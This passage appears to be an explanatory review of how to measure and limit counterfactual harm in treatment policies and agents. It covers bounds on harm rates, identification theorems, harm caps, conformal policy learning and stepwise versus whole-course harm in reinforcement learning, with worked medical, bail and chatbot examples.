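Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The survival rates alone cannot narrow them, because every value in the range is consistent with those rates.

In the two-treatment example, 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive on either drug. The harm rate for each drug is therefore between 0% and 20%. The lower bound is zero because survival rises, and the upper bound is the smaller of the share who survive untreated (50%) and the share who die on the drug (20%). The table shows three populations that would produce these trial results.

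| Per 100 patients | None harmed | 10 harmed | 20 harmed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Survive with or without the drug | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Saved by the drug | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Harmed by the drug | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Die with or without the drug | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Treatment 1 produces the "none harmed" population and treatment 2 produces the "10 harmed" population, but even a perfect trial could not show which drug produces which. A harm penalty can distinguish the drugs only if the designer already knows how they work, including that the allergy to treatment 2 is unrelated to whether a patient would recover untreated.

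Autopsies might confirm that all 20 deaths on treatment 2 were allergic reactions, but they would not show how many of those patients would have recovered without the drug. The range would therefore still be 0 to 20%.

An allergy test would be more useful. Suppose the trial showed that everyone who tests positive dies on treatment 2 and everyone else survives. Doctors could then test the untreated patients and count the survivors who have the allergy. If 10 of every 100 untreated patients were survivors with the allergy, the harm rate would be exactly 10%.

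### Narrowing the range with patient traits

Kallus proves that the harm rate is identified only when recorded traits are as informative as this allergy test. Among people with the same traits, everyone must have the same outcome under at least one of the two actions. Few medical records predict that well, but weaker predictors still narrow the range. Kallus applies the bounds separately to each group of people who share the same traits $x$, then averages over the groups:

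$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\;p_0(X)-p_1(X)\}\big]\;\le\;H\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{p_0(X),\;1-p_1(X)\}\big].$$

Suppose half the patients in a trial have a mild form of the disease and half have a severe form, with the following survival rates.

| | Survive untreated | Survive with the drug | Possible harm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mild | 90% | 85% | 5% to 15% |
| Severe | 10% | 75% | 0% to 10% |
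| Everyone, ignoring severity | 50% | 80% | 0% to 20% |
| Everyone, using severity | 50% | 80% | 2.5% to 12.5% |

The upper bound falls because a different rate limits the possible harm in each group. Only 15% of mild patients die on the drug, and only 10% of severe patients would have survived without it. The lower bound rises because the drug makes mild patients worse off on average.

Kallus points out that the lower bound on harm is always the average loss in groups like this one, weighted by their size. An agent that maximizes survival within each group would leave the mild patients untreated, and its lower bound would always be zero. A harm penalty can therefore change its choices only where a treatment raises a group's average survival, and there the data can never prove that the treatment harms anyone.

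Analysts have to estimate the survival rates for each combination of traits, often with a machine-learning model. If they put the model's predictions straight into the formula, any errors carry over into the bounds. Kallus instead divides the data into parts, fits the models on all but one part, and uses the actual outcomes in the remaining part to correct the predictions. He repeats this until each part has been held out once.

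In a randomized trial, where the probability of treatment is known, this correction works even if the model of outcomes is wrong. The analyst still needs a model to decide which of the two quantities inside the minimum is smaller for each person. Choosing the larger one by mistake makes the upper bound too high, so it is less precise but still valid. Similar mistakes make the lower bound too low, so it also remains valid.

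Kallus tests the method in a simulation with seven traits. When the traits don't predict the outcomes at all, the harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. As the traits become more predictive, the range shrinks to a single value of 25%.

He also applies it to a French experiment in which unemployed people received standard benefits, counselling from a public provider or counselling from a private one. The outcome is whether they found work within six months. Replacing private counselling with public counselling slightly raises the average employment rate, but a policymaker who looked only at that average could miss harm to some people. The lower bound on the harm rate is zero without data on people's traits, but with those data both the lower bound and the lower end of its confidence interval are positive. The same is true of moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling.

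The study is good evidence that each change would leave some people jobless who would otherwise have found work. It is much weaker evidence of how many, because the traits narrowed the ranges only a little. It also cannot show which people these are. Kallus suggests looking first at the people whose average outcome is no better after the change, and a policymaker could consider leaving them in their current programme.

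### Assumptions that give a single number

A designer who needs one number instead of a range has to add an assumption about how a person's two outcomes are related. The simplest is monotonicity, which here means the treatment never makes anyone worse off. It implies a harm rate of zero, which is correct for treatment 1 and wrong for treatment 2. Data can refute monotonicity, as the French experiment does for all three changes, but they cannot confirm it.

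Another assumption is that the two outcomes are independent among people with the same recorded traits. The harm rate in each group is then $p_0(x)(1-p_1(x))$. With no traits recorded, this formula gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% for both treatments in the two-treatment example, which is correct only for treatment 2.

The estimated harm rate also depends on which traits were recorded. In the example with mild and severe disease, assuming independence within each group gives a harm rate of 8%, but ignoring severity gives 10%. At most one of these figures can be right, and adding another trait could produce a third.

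Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, treat independence as one point on a scale. They use the correlation between a person's two outcomes, ρ (unrelated to the variance weight in the investment example). The covariance of the outcomes is the share of people who survive either way minus $p_0p_1$, and the share who survive either way is $p_0-H$. Rearranging gives

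$$H=p_0(1-p_1)-\rho\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)\,p_1(1-p_1)}.$$

For both treatments, the harm rate is $H=0.1-0.2\rho$. The correlation $\rho$ must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, because any other value would make the harm rate negative or higher than 20%. The correlation is 0.5 for treatment 1 and zero for treatment 2.

Wu and colleagues suggest asking experienced practitioners for a plausible range of correlations. If doctors thought the correlation was between 0.1 and 0.3, the harm rate would be between 4% and 8%. But doctors might find it hard to judge a quantity that nobody has observed, especially when its highest possible value changes from one drug to the next. Its sign is easier to judge because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a patient's general health affects both outcomes, so the correlation is usually positive. When it is, the harm rate calculated by assuming independence is an upper bound.

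One of their examples is Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis. In the trial that led to its approval in 2001, 31% of control patients died within 28 days, and the drug lowered that rate by 6 percentage points. The table applies their formula to these figures and gives the value of λ above which a harm-penalized agent that counts only survival would reject the drug.

| Correlation between outcomes | Harm rate | Agent rejects the drug if λ exceeds |
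|---|---:|---:|
| −0.39 (lowest possible) | 25% | 0.24 |
| 0 | 17% | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 12% | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 1% | 4.9 |
| 0.86 (highest possible) | 0% | never |

An agent with λ = 1 would reject the drug at a correlation of 0.5 and accept it at 0.8, although the trial results are the same. The choice of correlation can therefore affect the agent's decision as much as the choice of λ.

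Wu and colleagues mention that the drug was later found to increase serious bleeding by 1.5 points and was withdrawn from the market in 2011. But this increase is weak support for measuring the harm rate, because it is an average effect that the trial could detect without any assumption about correlation.

### Outcomes measured on a scale

For outcomes such as a symptom score, a correlation is not enough to determine the harm rate. Li and colleagues therefore assume a copula, a function that combines the separate distributions of two quantities into a joint distribution. They choose its form and its correlation in advance. For a Gaussian copula, which joins the outcomes in the way a two-dimensional normal distribution would, they give the harm rate as

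$$H=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_0-m_1}{\sqrt{s_0^2+s_1^2-2\rho s_0s_1}}\right),$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the average outcomes under the default and the treatment, $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the standard deviations, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The formula also needs each outcome to be normally distributed, which a Gaussian copula does not guarantee.

Suppose a drug raises the average score on a health scale by 5 points, and scores with and without it are jointly normal, each with a standard deviation of 10. The harm rate, the share of people who score lower with the drug than without it, depends on the correlation between each person's two scores. It is 36% at a correlation of zero, 31% at 0.5, 13% at 0.9 and zero at 1.

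Li and colleagues acknowledge that data cannot identify the correlation, and they recommend repeating the analysis with a range of values. This is sensible, but it does not test the choice of copula. In the health-scale example, even a correlation of −1 gives a harm rate of only 40%, while Kallus's bounds for outcomes on a scale allow up to 80% with the same two distributions. Trying every correlation would therefore still miss half of the possible range. A harm rate of 80% would occur if most patients lost a little and a minority gained a lot.

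Li and colleagues' check has another gap. They trained treatment policies on data from synthetic HIV patients, using correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. They report a harm rate of 26.8% for the policy trained without a harm penalty in all three cases, although their formula should generally give a fixed policy different harm rates at different correlations. They seem to have varied the correlation when training the penalized policies but not when measuring harm. If so, the check indicates how much the training depends on the assumption, but not how uncertain the reported harm rates are.

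### Why the harm term fails the additivity test

A better statistical method cannot remove the need for these assumptions. Koch and Imai prove this with their additivity theorem, whose current version dates from June 2026. They consider a loss $\ell(d;y)$, which is the cost of decision $d$ for a person whose potential outcomes under the available options are $y=(y_0,y_1,\ldots)$. In symbols, an additive loss has the form

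$$\ell(d;y)=c(y)+\sum_k w_k(d,y_k).$$

Each $w_k$ involves a single potential outcome, and $c(y)$ is the same for every decision. The theorem assumes that no hidden factors influenced both treatment and outcome, and that people with any given traits had some chance of receiving each option. Under these assumptions, the data identify the difference in expected loss between any two policies in every population if and only if the loss is additive.

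Additivity is enough because an analyst can estimate the average of each $w_k$ from people who received option $k$, and the average of $c(y)$, which may be unknowable, cancels when the analyst compares two policies.

A harm penalty does not have this form. Let $D$ be 1 if the agent treats and 0 if it does not. The harm to a person is then

$$D\,Y(0)\,(1-Y(1))=D\,Y(0)-D\,Y(0)\,Y(1).$$

The term $D\,Y(0)$ involves only one potential outcome, so it could be one of the $w_k$. The term $D\,Y(0)\,Y(1)$ cannot be one of the $w_k$ because it multiplies two potential outcomes, and it cannot be part of $c(y)$ because it is zero when the agent does not treat.

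Two pairs of patients show why this prevents identification. In the first pair, the drug would save one patient and kill the other. In the second, one patient would survive either way and the other would die either way. In both pairs, exactly one patient survives if both take the drug and exactly one survives if neither does, so no trial could tell the pairs apart. Treatment must therefore have the same total value for both pairs under any objective that data can identify.

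Koch and Imai derive this condition as an exact test for two options and a binary outcome. Under the harm-penalized objective, treating the saved patient gains 1 and treating the harmed patient loses 1+λ, for a total of −λ. Treating the other pair changes nothing, so its total is zero. The totals are equal only if λ = 0. In the earlier table of three populations, replacing ten saved-and-harmed pairs per 100 patients with ten of the other pairs turns the "10 harmed" population into the "none harmed" one.

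The allergy test identified the harm rate exactly, which is consistent with the theorem. The theorem requires a loss to be identified in every possible population, and the allergy test works only where its result fully determines the outcome under the drug. Assuming monotonicity also avoids the problem, because it rules out some combinations of outcomes.

### Two options and three

With two options, an additive loss always ranks policies the same way as an ordinary one. For example, suppose a hospital gives its agent 1 point if the patient survives and deducts $r$ points if the patient would have survived under the other option. The score is $Y(D)-rY(1-D)$. Adding $r(Y(0)+Y(1))$, which is the same whatever the agent does, gives $(1+r)Y(D)$, so the agent maximizes survival.

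The deduction cancels because, unlike a harm penalty, it also applies to patients who would survive either way. It can still affect decisions if treatment has a cost, because survival then counts for $1+r$ times as much relative to that cost. But the hospital could get the same result by giving survival more weight in an ordinary utility function.

The same argument works for any additive loss. With two options, additivity makes the difference in loss between treating and not treating a function of $Y(1)$ minus a function of $Y(0)$. An ordinary loss that uses the first function when the agent treats and the second when it does not gives the same difference.

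With three options, the comparison between two of them can also depend on the outcome of the third. An ordinary loss cannot represent this dependence, because it compares two options using only their own outcomes. Koch and Imai illustrate the difference with invented numbers for their bail example, in which a judge can release, supervise or detain an arrestee. In the example, 40% of arrestees would commit no crime if released, 45% would commit none if supervised, and detention prevents all crime. The loss is 1 for a crime, 0.03 for supervision and 0.3 for detention.

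On these costs alone, detention is best, with an average loss of 0.3 compared with 0.58 for supervision and 0.6 for release. Koch and Imai then add the penalty for each milder option that would also have led to no crime, which is $r$ for a detained arrestee and $r/10$ for a supervised one. The average losses become

- 0.6 for release,
- $0.58+0.04r$ for supervision,
- $0.3+0.85r$ for detention.

Detention is best until $r$ reaches about 0.35, then supervision until $r$ reaches 0.5, and release after that.

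A harm penalty still cannot be identified when there are three options. Suppose the judge also wants to penalize supervision for arrestees who would commit a crime if supervised but not if released. These arrestees make up 20% of Koch and Imai's invented population. Data can identify the 40% and 45% figures, but those figures are compatible with any share of such arrestees from zero to 40%.

### Penalizing the worst case

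Richens and colleagues suggest that a designer who lacks a good causal model should penalize the upper bound on harm instead of harm itself. For survival, a treatment's score is then

$$p_1-\lambda\min\{p_0,\;1-p_1\},$$

and the default scores $p_0$. The designer can calculate both from a trial.

They state that this ensures the desired degree of harm aversion, which is true for departures from the default. If a treatment scores higher than the default, the gain in survival is more than λ times the upper bound on the harm rate, and so more than λ times the true rate. The treatment therefore saves more than 1+λ patients for each one it harms, however each patient's outcomes under the two options are paired.

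The appendix that proposes this method has an error in a related formula for the harm to a patient who has died after treatment. The highest possible chance that she would have lived under the default is the smaller of 1 and $p_0/(1-p_1)$, but Richens and colleagues invert the ratio. For treatment 2, their version gives a maximum of 0.4, below the true value of 0.5. The bound on the overall harm rate is correct.

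However, the method does not help an agent choose between treatments. The score always rises with $p_1$, so the agent ranks treatments by survival, whatever λ is. Treatments 1 and 2 get the same score. If treatment 2 cured 81% of patients, the agent would prefer it at any λ, whereas an agent with the correct causal model would switch to treatment 1 once λ exceeded about 0.105. The worst-case penalty only makes the agent more reluctant to leave the default.

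That reluctance can lead to avoidable deaths. In the original example, either drug raises survival by 30 percentage points and has an upper bound on harm of 20%, so the worst-case agent leaves everyone untreated if λ exceeds 1.5, and 30 more patients in every 100 die than if they had been treated. With the correct model, the agent would give treatment 1 at any λ, because that drug harms nobody.

The penalty is too cautious whenever the true harm rate is well below the upper bound. Wu and colleagues show that the rate equals the bound only if nobody would survive under both options or nobody would die under both. If 20% of patients die on a drug and half would die untreated, the harm rate reaches the bound only if every patient who dies on the drug would have lived without it. This is hard to believe of a serious disease, which usually kills some patients whichever available treatment they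 get.

Data on patients' traits can make the agent less cautious. In the example with mild and severe disease, the drug raises survival among severe patients by 65 percentage points, and the upper bound on harm for this group is 10%. The agent would treat them at any λ up to 6.5. If the designer also assumed that the correlation between outcomes was not negative, the upper bound would fall to 2.5% and the limit on λ would rise to 26.

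Wu and colleagues also describe using a weighted average of the lower and upper bounds. When a drug raises average survival, the basic lower bound is zero, so using the average has the same effect as using a smaller λ. For example, giving the upper bound half the weight is equivalent to halving λ.

Koch and Imai mention minimax regret, a standard rule for decisions with unknown probabilities, which picks the option whose worst shortfall from the best possible choice is smallest. In the two-treatment example, suppose the agent must either treat everyone with one of the drugs or treat nobody. Treating nobody could fall short by 0.3, if the drug is harmless. Treating everyone could fall short by $0.2\lambda-0.3$, if the drug harms 20% of people. The agent therefore treats everyone if λ is below 3, which is twice the limit under the worst-case penalty.

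These adjustments help least when deaths are rare. An agent with λ = 1 that assumes independent outcomes rejects the earlier drug that cuts deaths from 2% to 1.5%. The worst-case agent rejects it too, because ruling out negative correlations lowers the upper bound on the drug's harm rate only from 1.5% to 1.47%. The designer would have to assume a correlation of more than about 0.57 for the agent to accept the drug, and no trial could confirm that assumption.

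## Learning treatment policies under a cap on the harm rate

A designer who doesn't want to choose a harm weight can limit harm directly. The agent then looks for the treatment rule with the best average outcome among all rules whose harm rate is at most α. Suppose there are two options and the outcome is survival. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the rule treats a person with traits $x$, and let $H(x)$ be the harm rate of treatment among such people. With $p_0(x)$ and $p_1(x)$ again as the survival rates without and with treatment, the problem is

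$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(X)\,(p_1(X)-p_0(X))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(X)\,H(X)\big]\le\alpha.$$

The quantity on the left is the gain in survival over treating nobody.

### How a cap sets the harm weight

A cap of 5% is easier to explain to a patient or a regulator than a λ of 2, but it implies a harm weight all the same. Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, prove that the best capped rule treats people with traits $x$ only if

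$$p_1(x)-p_0(x)>\lambda\,H(x),$$

where λ takes whatever value brings the harm rate to α. This is the rule that a harm-penalized agent with the same λ would follow. If the agent can treat everyone who gains on average without exceeding the cap, λ is zero. As the cap falls, λ rises.

Treating each group of patients increases survival by some amount but also causes some harm. To increase survival the most under the cap, the agent starts with the group that has the highest survival gain per unit of harm and works down until it reaches the cap. The implied λ is this ratio for the last group it can treat.

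In Mueller and Pearl's example, a drug saves 49 men in 100 and kills 21, while it saves 28 women in 100 and kills none. Suppose a clinic has equal numbers of men and women and doesn't ask the men whether they would choose the drug. Treating everyone gives a harm rate of 10.5%. Under a 5% cap, the agent treats all the women and 48% of the men, chosen by lottery. Treating men gives a net survival gain of 28 points for 21 points of harm, so the implied λ is 28/21, or 1.33, the same threshold as for a penalized agent. Of every 100 men, 52 go untreated, including 11 whom the drug would have killed and 26 who die but whom it would have saved.

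The implied λ depends on who else is in the population. In a clinic where 80% of patients are women, treating everyone harms only 4.2%, so the same 5% cap allows every man to have the drug and λ is zero. Under the cap, whether a man gets treated depends on the share of women at his clinic, although his prospects are the same in both places. With a fixed λ, men in both clinics get the same treatment, and the number of people harmed varies instead. A regulator responsible for the total harm might reasonably prefer the cap, but a doctor treating one man has little reason to.

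A cap that is easy to meet also does not prevent pointless harm. In the original two-treatment example, any positive λ leads the agent to choose the harmless treatment 1. But a cap of 10% or more also allows treatment 2, so the agent is indifferent between the two unless the designer tells it to break ties in favour of less harm.

Wu, Jiang and Luo suggest using the link in the other direction, by trying several pairs of weights on benefit and harm, calculating the harm rate each pair would produce, and picking one that seems acceptable. This is a sensible way to choose λ, but their conversion formula has an algebraic error. If each patient saved counts $b$ and each patient harmed counts $h$, the harm weight is $h/b-1$. They give $h/(b-h)$ and require $b$ to be larger than $h$, which excludes anyone who thinks harm should count for more than benefit.

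### Capping a quantity that data cannot identify

The agent can't apply the rule directly, because a trial gives only a range for $H(x)$. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to deal with this in *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*. They classify people by their pair of potential outcomes, derive an upper bound on a policy's harm rate, and search for the policy with the highest reward among those whose bound is within the limit. They also prove that the learned policy's reward approaches the best achievable one as the amount of data grows.

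According to Jin and Egami, the method assumes that a person's two outcomes are not negatively correlated. In that case $H(x)$ is at most $p_0(x)(1-p_1(x))$, its value under independence. The assumption is often plausible, but it fails for the men in Mueller and Pearl's example. Their survival rate is 21% without the drug and 49% with it, so the assumption implies a harm rate of at most 0.21 × 0.51, or 10.7%. Their true harm rate is 21%. A clinic that treated only men and relied on the 10.7% figure would conclude that a 5% cap allowed it to treat 47% of them. The drug would then harm 9.8% of all the clinic's patients, almost twice the cap.

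The pessimistic strategy of Wu, Jiang and Luo avoids this by capping the highest harm rate consistent with the trial results. For the men this rate is 21%, so the clinic would treat 24% of them to stay within the cap. The drug harms none of the women, but their trial results are identical to the men's, so a clinic for women that relied on the trial alone would also treat only 24% of its patients.

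Wu, Jiang and Luo also offer a compromise that replaces the highest individual bounds with, say, the 90th percentile of all the bounds. They claim that the true harm rate then stays below the cap with 90% probability, but this doesn't follow. Suppose the bound is 1% for 90% of people and 40% for the rest. The 90th percentile is 1%, so the method assigns everyone a bound of 1% and allows the whole population to be treated under a 1% cap, even though the actual harm rate could be as high as 4.9%.

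### Treating each decision as a test

Even the pessimistic strategy depends on models that predict survival from people's traits, and errors in those models can push the harm rate above the cap. Jin and Egami remove that dependence with conformal policy learning. Conformal methods compare a new case with earlier cases from the same population. They don't need a correct model, because the new case is equally likely to have any rank among all the cases.

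For each new person, the method tests the hypothesis that treatment would harm her, and treats her only if the evidence against that hypothesis is strong enough. In a trial that assigned treatment by coin flip, it works as follows.

1. Use part of the trial data to fit models that predict each person's chance of a good outcome with and without treatment. Set the rest aside for calibration.
2. Flag everyone in the calibration data who had a bad outcome with treatment or a good outcome without it.
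3. For each type of person, keep only the calibration data from the arm of the trial that is expected to produce fewer flags.
4. Give each person a score, which is her predicted gain from treatment divided by the highest harm rate that the predictions allow.
5. Calculate a p-value for the new person from the people kept in step 3:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of flagged people who score at least as high as she does}}{1+\text{number of people kept}}.$$

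6. Treat her if $p\le\alpha$ and her predicted gain is positive.

The flags in step 2 stand in for whether treatment would harm a person, which nobody can observe. Treatment harms a person if she would do badly with it and well without it. Every such person gets a flag whichever arm she was in, but so do many people whom treatment would not harm, such as treated patients who would have died anyway.

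Step 3, which Jin and Egami call selective calibration, removes as many of these false flags as it can. Suppose 10% of one type of patient recover untreated and 60% recover with treatment. The method would flag 40% of these patients in the treated arm but only 10% in the untreated arm. Their harm rate can't exceed 10%, so the untreated arm gives the tighter limit, and the method discards the treated patients of this type. The coin flip put about half of each type in each arm, so the remaining patients still have the same mix of traits as the population.

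Suppose 999 people remain and α is 5%. If 30 flagged people score at least as high as a new patient, her p-value is 31/1,000, or 3.1%, and she gets the treatment. If 70 do, her p-value is 7.1%, and she doesn't. The p-value is roughly the worst-case harm rate from treating everyone who scores at least as high as she does. With n people remaining, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For 18 people that is about 5.3%, so the method couldn't treat anyone at this cap.

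The cap would hold if we knew which of the 1,000 people (the 999 plus the new person) treatment would harm, and the p-value counted only them. The method could then harm the new person only if she were among the 50 highest scorers in that group, since anyone lower would have a p-value above 5%. She is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 people, so the chance that she is one of those 50 is at most 5%. The real p-value counts everyone with a flag, so it is never lower, and the cap still holds.

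The cap holds even if the predictions are inaccurate, because the argument doesn't assume accuracy. Poor predictions produce a poor ranking, so fewer people who would benefit get treated. If the predictions approach the true rates as the data grow, the average outcome approaches the best that any rule can achieve while keeping worst-case harm within the cap.

### What the cap promises each person

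Conformal policy learning with a 5% cap ensures that the people it treats and harms make up at most 5% of the population. If treatment would harm 4% of the population, the method could treat every one of them and still meet the cap. This protects individuals less than the word "test" suggests, because an ordinary test at the 5% level would wrongly approve treatment for at most 5% of the people whom treatment would harm.

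A person's worst-case harm rate is close to zero only if people like her almost always do badly without treatment or almost always do well with it. A rule that treats most of the population under a small cap has to treat mostly such people. If it treats 80% of the population and the worst-case harm rate across the whole population is 4%, the average worst-case rate among those treated is 5%. But the method can also lead to treating someone whose own worst-case rate is 40%, if her expected gain is large and there are few people like her. In one of Jin and Egami's simulations, with a cap of 1%, the version that maximizes the average outcome used most of the cap on a group with large gains and relatively high worst-case harm. A version that maximizes the number of people treated favoured two groups with smaller gains and lower worst-case harm.

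The cap applies to an average over people, so a rule can also meet it without identifying anyone at risk. For example, treating a random 5% of the population can't harm more than 5% of it. Meeting the cap is therefore weak evidence that a rule is good, and a designer should also check how much the rule improves outcomes. To protect a particular group, Jin and Egami suggest calibrating on data from that group alone. With a separate 5% cap for men, 24% of the men in Mueller and Pearl's example would get the drug, regardless of how many women attended the clinic.

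For randomized trials, the guarantee holds at any sample size if future patients come from the same population. It holds only on average over the trials that might have taken place, so the rule learned from one unlucky trial could exceed the cap. If the trial gave some types of people a higher chance of treatment than others, the method weights the calibration data to correct for this.

Hospital records allow a weaker guarantee, because the analyst has to estimate how doctors chose whom to treat. Jin and Egami adjust the weights so that the calibration data match the full sample on the quantities that matter most for the cap. As the data grow, the harm rate then approaches a value no greater than α if either the model of doctors' choices or the models of outcomes are correct. This result also requires that no hidden factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome. When Jin and Egami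 made both kinds of model wrong in a simulation, the harm rate moderately exceeded the cap.

### Simulated trials and a chatbot for conspiracy beliefs

Jin and Egami compared five methods on simulated trials with 500 to 2,000 participants and a cap of 10%. They ran each setting 200 times and paired each person's outcomes so that harm was as high as the data allowed. Both versions of conformal policy learning kept the average harm rate at or below the cap. The other three methods exceeded it by a wide margin: the method of Li, Zheng and colleagues, a decision tree that maximized the average outcome, and a rule that treated a model-based estimate of the worst-case harm rate as correct.

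The first two failures are weak evidence of how these methods would perform in practice, because the simulation was designed to violate the correlation assumption of Li, Zheng and colleagues, and the decision tree wasn't designed to limit harm. The third comparison is more informative, because that rule was designed to meet the same worst-case cap and failed only because of errors in its predictions.

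The paper also applies its method to an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which people named a conspiracy theory they believed and then talked to a GPT model. The model tried to argue the treated participants out of the belief and had a neutral conversation with the others. A good outcome was a belief score below 50 afterwards. A person is therefore harmed if they score 50 or above after the persuasive conversation but would have scored below 50 after a neutral one. With the harm rate capped at 2.5%, the results for 667 people whose data were not used for training or calibration were as follows.

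| Rule | People treated | Estimated share ending below 50 | Estimated worst-case harm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 27.4% | 3.9% |
| Conformal, best average outcome | 605 | 25.4% | 2.5% |
| Conformal, most people treated | 615 | 25.0% | 2.1% |
| Treat a random 2.5% | 16 | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 10.0% | 0% |

The method treated more than 90% of people because the neutral chat rarely worked. Only 10% of the people who had it ended below 50, so the harm rate could be at most 10%, and data on people's traits lowered that limit to 3.9%. The rule mainly treated people who began with firm beliefs, for whom the persuasive chat made a large difference and the neutral chat would seldom have been enough.

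Jin and Egami write that treating everyone violates the constraint, but the 3.9% is an estimate of an upper bound, so the true harm rate could be much lower. The estimate also has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. If we take the figures at face value, the cap leaves about 13 more people out of 667 at 50 or above to spare at most ten from harm. That implies a λ of at least 1.4, which seems high for a conversation whose worst result is that someone keeps a belief they already had.

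Treating a random 2.5% is also too weak a baseline. If treating everyone harms at most 3.9% of people, treating a random 64% harms at most 2.5%, and about 21% of people would end below 50. Conformal policy learning still does better, with 25% ending below 50, but its advantage is much smaller than it appears in the table.

### Patients who are already on a treatment

These methods choose between treatment and no treatment, but a hospital's patients are often already on one of several treatments. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) therefore measures harm against a reference policy, the hospital's current practice, which can give similar patients different treatments, even at random. The agent decides which patients to switch, and to what, while keeping the worst-case harm from switching within a cap.

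Scauda and colleagues show that the best plan is often to rank groups of patients by a priority score. A group consists of people with the same traits and the same current treatment. Its score is the average gain from switching to the best treatment for people with those traits, divided by the worst-case harm of that switch. The agent switches groups one by one, starting with the highest score, until it reaches the cap. Scauda and colleagues call this a lexical ordering. Jin and Egami independently arrived at the same score for the case where nobody is on treatment yet.

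Scauda and colleagues illustrate the ranking with three treatments, here called A, B and C, and two types of patient. B is best for type 1 and C for type 2. Each row of the table represents a sixth of the population, and the remaining third are already on their best treatment.

| Type | Switch | Success rate before and after | Gain (points) | Worst-case harm | Priority score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
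| 1 | A to B | 15% to 65% | 50 | 15% | 3.3 |
| 1 | C to B | 20% to 65% | 45 | 20% | 2.25 |
| 2 | A to C | 55% to 95% | 40 | 5% | 8 |
| 2 | B to C | 65% to 95% | 30 | 5% | 6 |

An agent that started with the largest gains would switch type 1 patients from A to B first. Under a cap of 1.67%, it could switch only two thirds of them, which would raise the overall success rate by 5.6 points. Under the same cap, an agent that followed the priority scores could switch all the type 2 patients who are on A or B, which would raise the rate by 11.7 points.

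The type 2 patients on A go straight to C, although B would also be a smaller improvement. Scauda and colleagues call this leapfrogging. Moving these patients to B has a worst-case harm of 35%, compared with 5% for C. With binary outcomes, worst-case harm is again the smaller of the current success rate and the new treatment's failure rate. A better treatment fails less often, so it brings a larger gain with no more worst-case harm. Under a tight cap, the agent therefore switches fewer patients but never moves anyone to a second-best treatment. The full proof is harder because it has to cover plans with several switches whose worst cases can't all occur together.

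A limit on spending doesn't lead to leapfrogging, since the best treatment may be too expensive. A cap on the size of losses doesn't always lead to it either when outcomes lie on a scale. In an example adapted from the paper, patients score 2 with probability 30% and otherwise 0 on treatment A, always 1 on B, and 2 with probability 60% and otherwise 0 on C. C has the best average, but 30% of patients might lose two points each by moving to it from A, an expected harm of 0.6. On B, those patients would lose only one point each, an expected harm of 0.3. With a cap of 0.3, moving everyone from A to B raises the average from 0.6 to 1, while moving half to C raises it only to 0.9.

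Leapfrogging is certain in such cases only if the best treatment gives patients at least as good a chance of reaching each level of the scale as any other treatment does. C fails this condition because it leaves 40% of patients at 0 and B leaves none. The harm measure must also count losing two points as no worse than losing one point twice, so a designer who especially wants to avoid large losses can't rely on the result.

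Scauda and colleagues also rank 24 possible treatment switches using data on 987 patients in ten arms of I-SPY2, a breast cancer trial. Each switch is for one cancer subtype and one current treatment, and the outcome is whether the cancer disappears completely before surgery. The rankings by average gain and by priority score differ noticeably, with a rank correlation of 0.61. The correlation rises to 0.83 when they compute the score assuming that a patient's outcomes are not negatively correlated.

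The data are too sparse to support either order with much confidence. In simulations with the trial's group sizes, only about half of the switches estimated to be in the top three or top six belonged there. The trial also changed its assignment probabilities as results came in, so the raw response rates may not reflect the treatments' effects. The authors warn against using the analysis as clinical advice.

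They suggest that regulators could repeat the process as new data and treatments arrive. Each repetition would make the current policy the new reference and allow further harm up to the cap. In the example with treatments A, B and C, switching everyone to their best treatment has a worst-case harm rate of 7.5%. A hospital with a 1.67% cap could make that switch in five rounds, complying with the cap each time, even with no new data. To limit the total harm, it would have to keep measuring against its original policy.

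## Penalizing harm in reinforcement learning

The treatment rules considered so far make one decision per person, but many agents act repeatedly. A doctor may change a patient's HIV drugs from month to month, and a self-driving truck has to steer and brake continuously. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, by maximizing its total reward over time. Rewards usually count for less the later they come. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward is worth 10% less for each step of delay.

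### Harm at each step and harm over the whole course

Designers can measure harm in two ways when an agent acts repeatedly. Stepwise harm compares the immediate outcome of each action with the outcome the default action would have had at that step. Whole-course harm compares the full sequence of outcomes with the sequence that would have followed under the default. For whole-course harm, the default has to be a policy, because it must specify an action for every later state.

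The two measures can give different results. Suppose patients on standard care score 10 points on a health scale every month. A new drug adds one point a month, but in a quarter of patients it also does lasting damage that lowers every later score by two points, whether or not they stay on the drug. After the first month, these patients score 9 on the drug and would score 8 without it. The drug always does better than standard care given each patient's state at the start of the month, so stepwise harm is zero. But over a year, the damaged patients score a total of 110 points instead of the 120 they would have scored on standard care. An agent that maximizes the average total would still choose the drug, because the other patients score 132 and the average is 126.5.

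Stepwise harm can also be too high. If an operation makes a patient 5 points worse off in the first month and 2 points better off in each of the next eleven, she is 17 points better off over the year, but the operation counts as harm in the first month.

Stepwise harm has the advantage of requiring fewer assumptions than whole-course harm. An analyst has to assume how two outcomes are related at a single step, whereas whole-course harm depends on how a person's entire future would have gone under the default.

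### Braking as the default policy

In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) measure harm over an agent's whole trajectory. To their knowledge, they are the first to apply counterfactual reasoning, and counterfactual harm in particular, to constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent maximizes reward subject to limits such as avoiding collisions.

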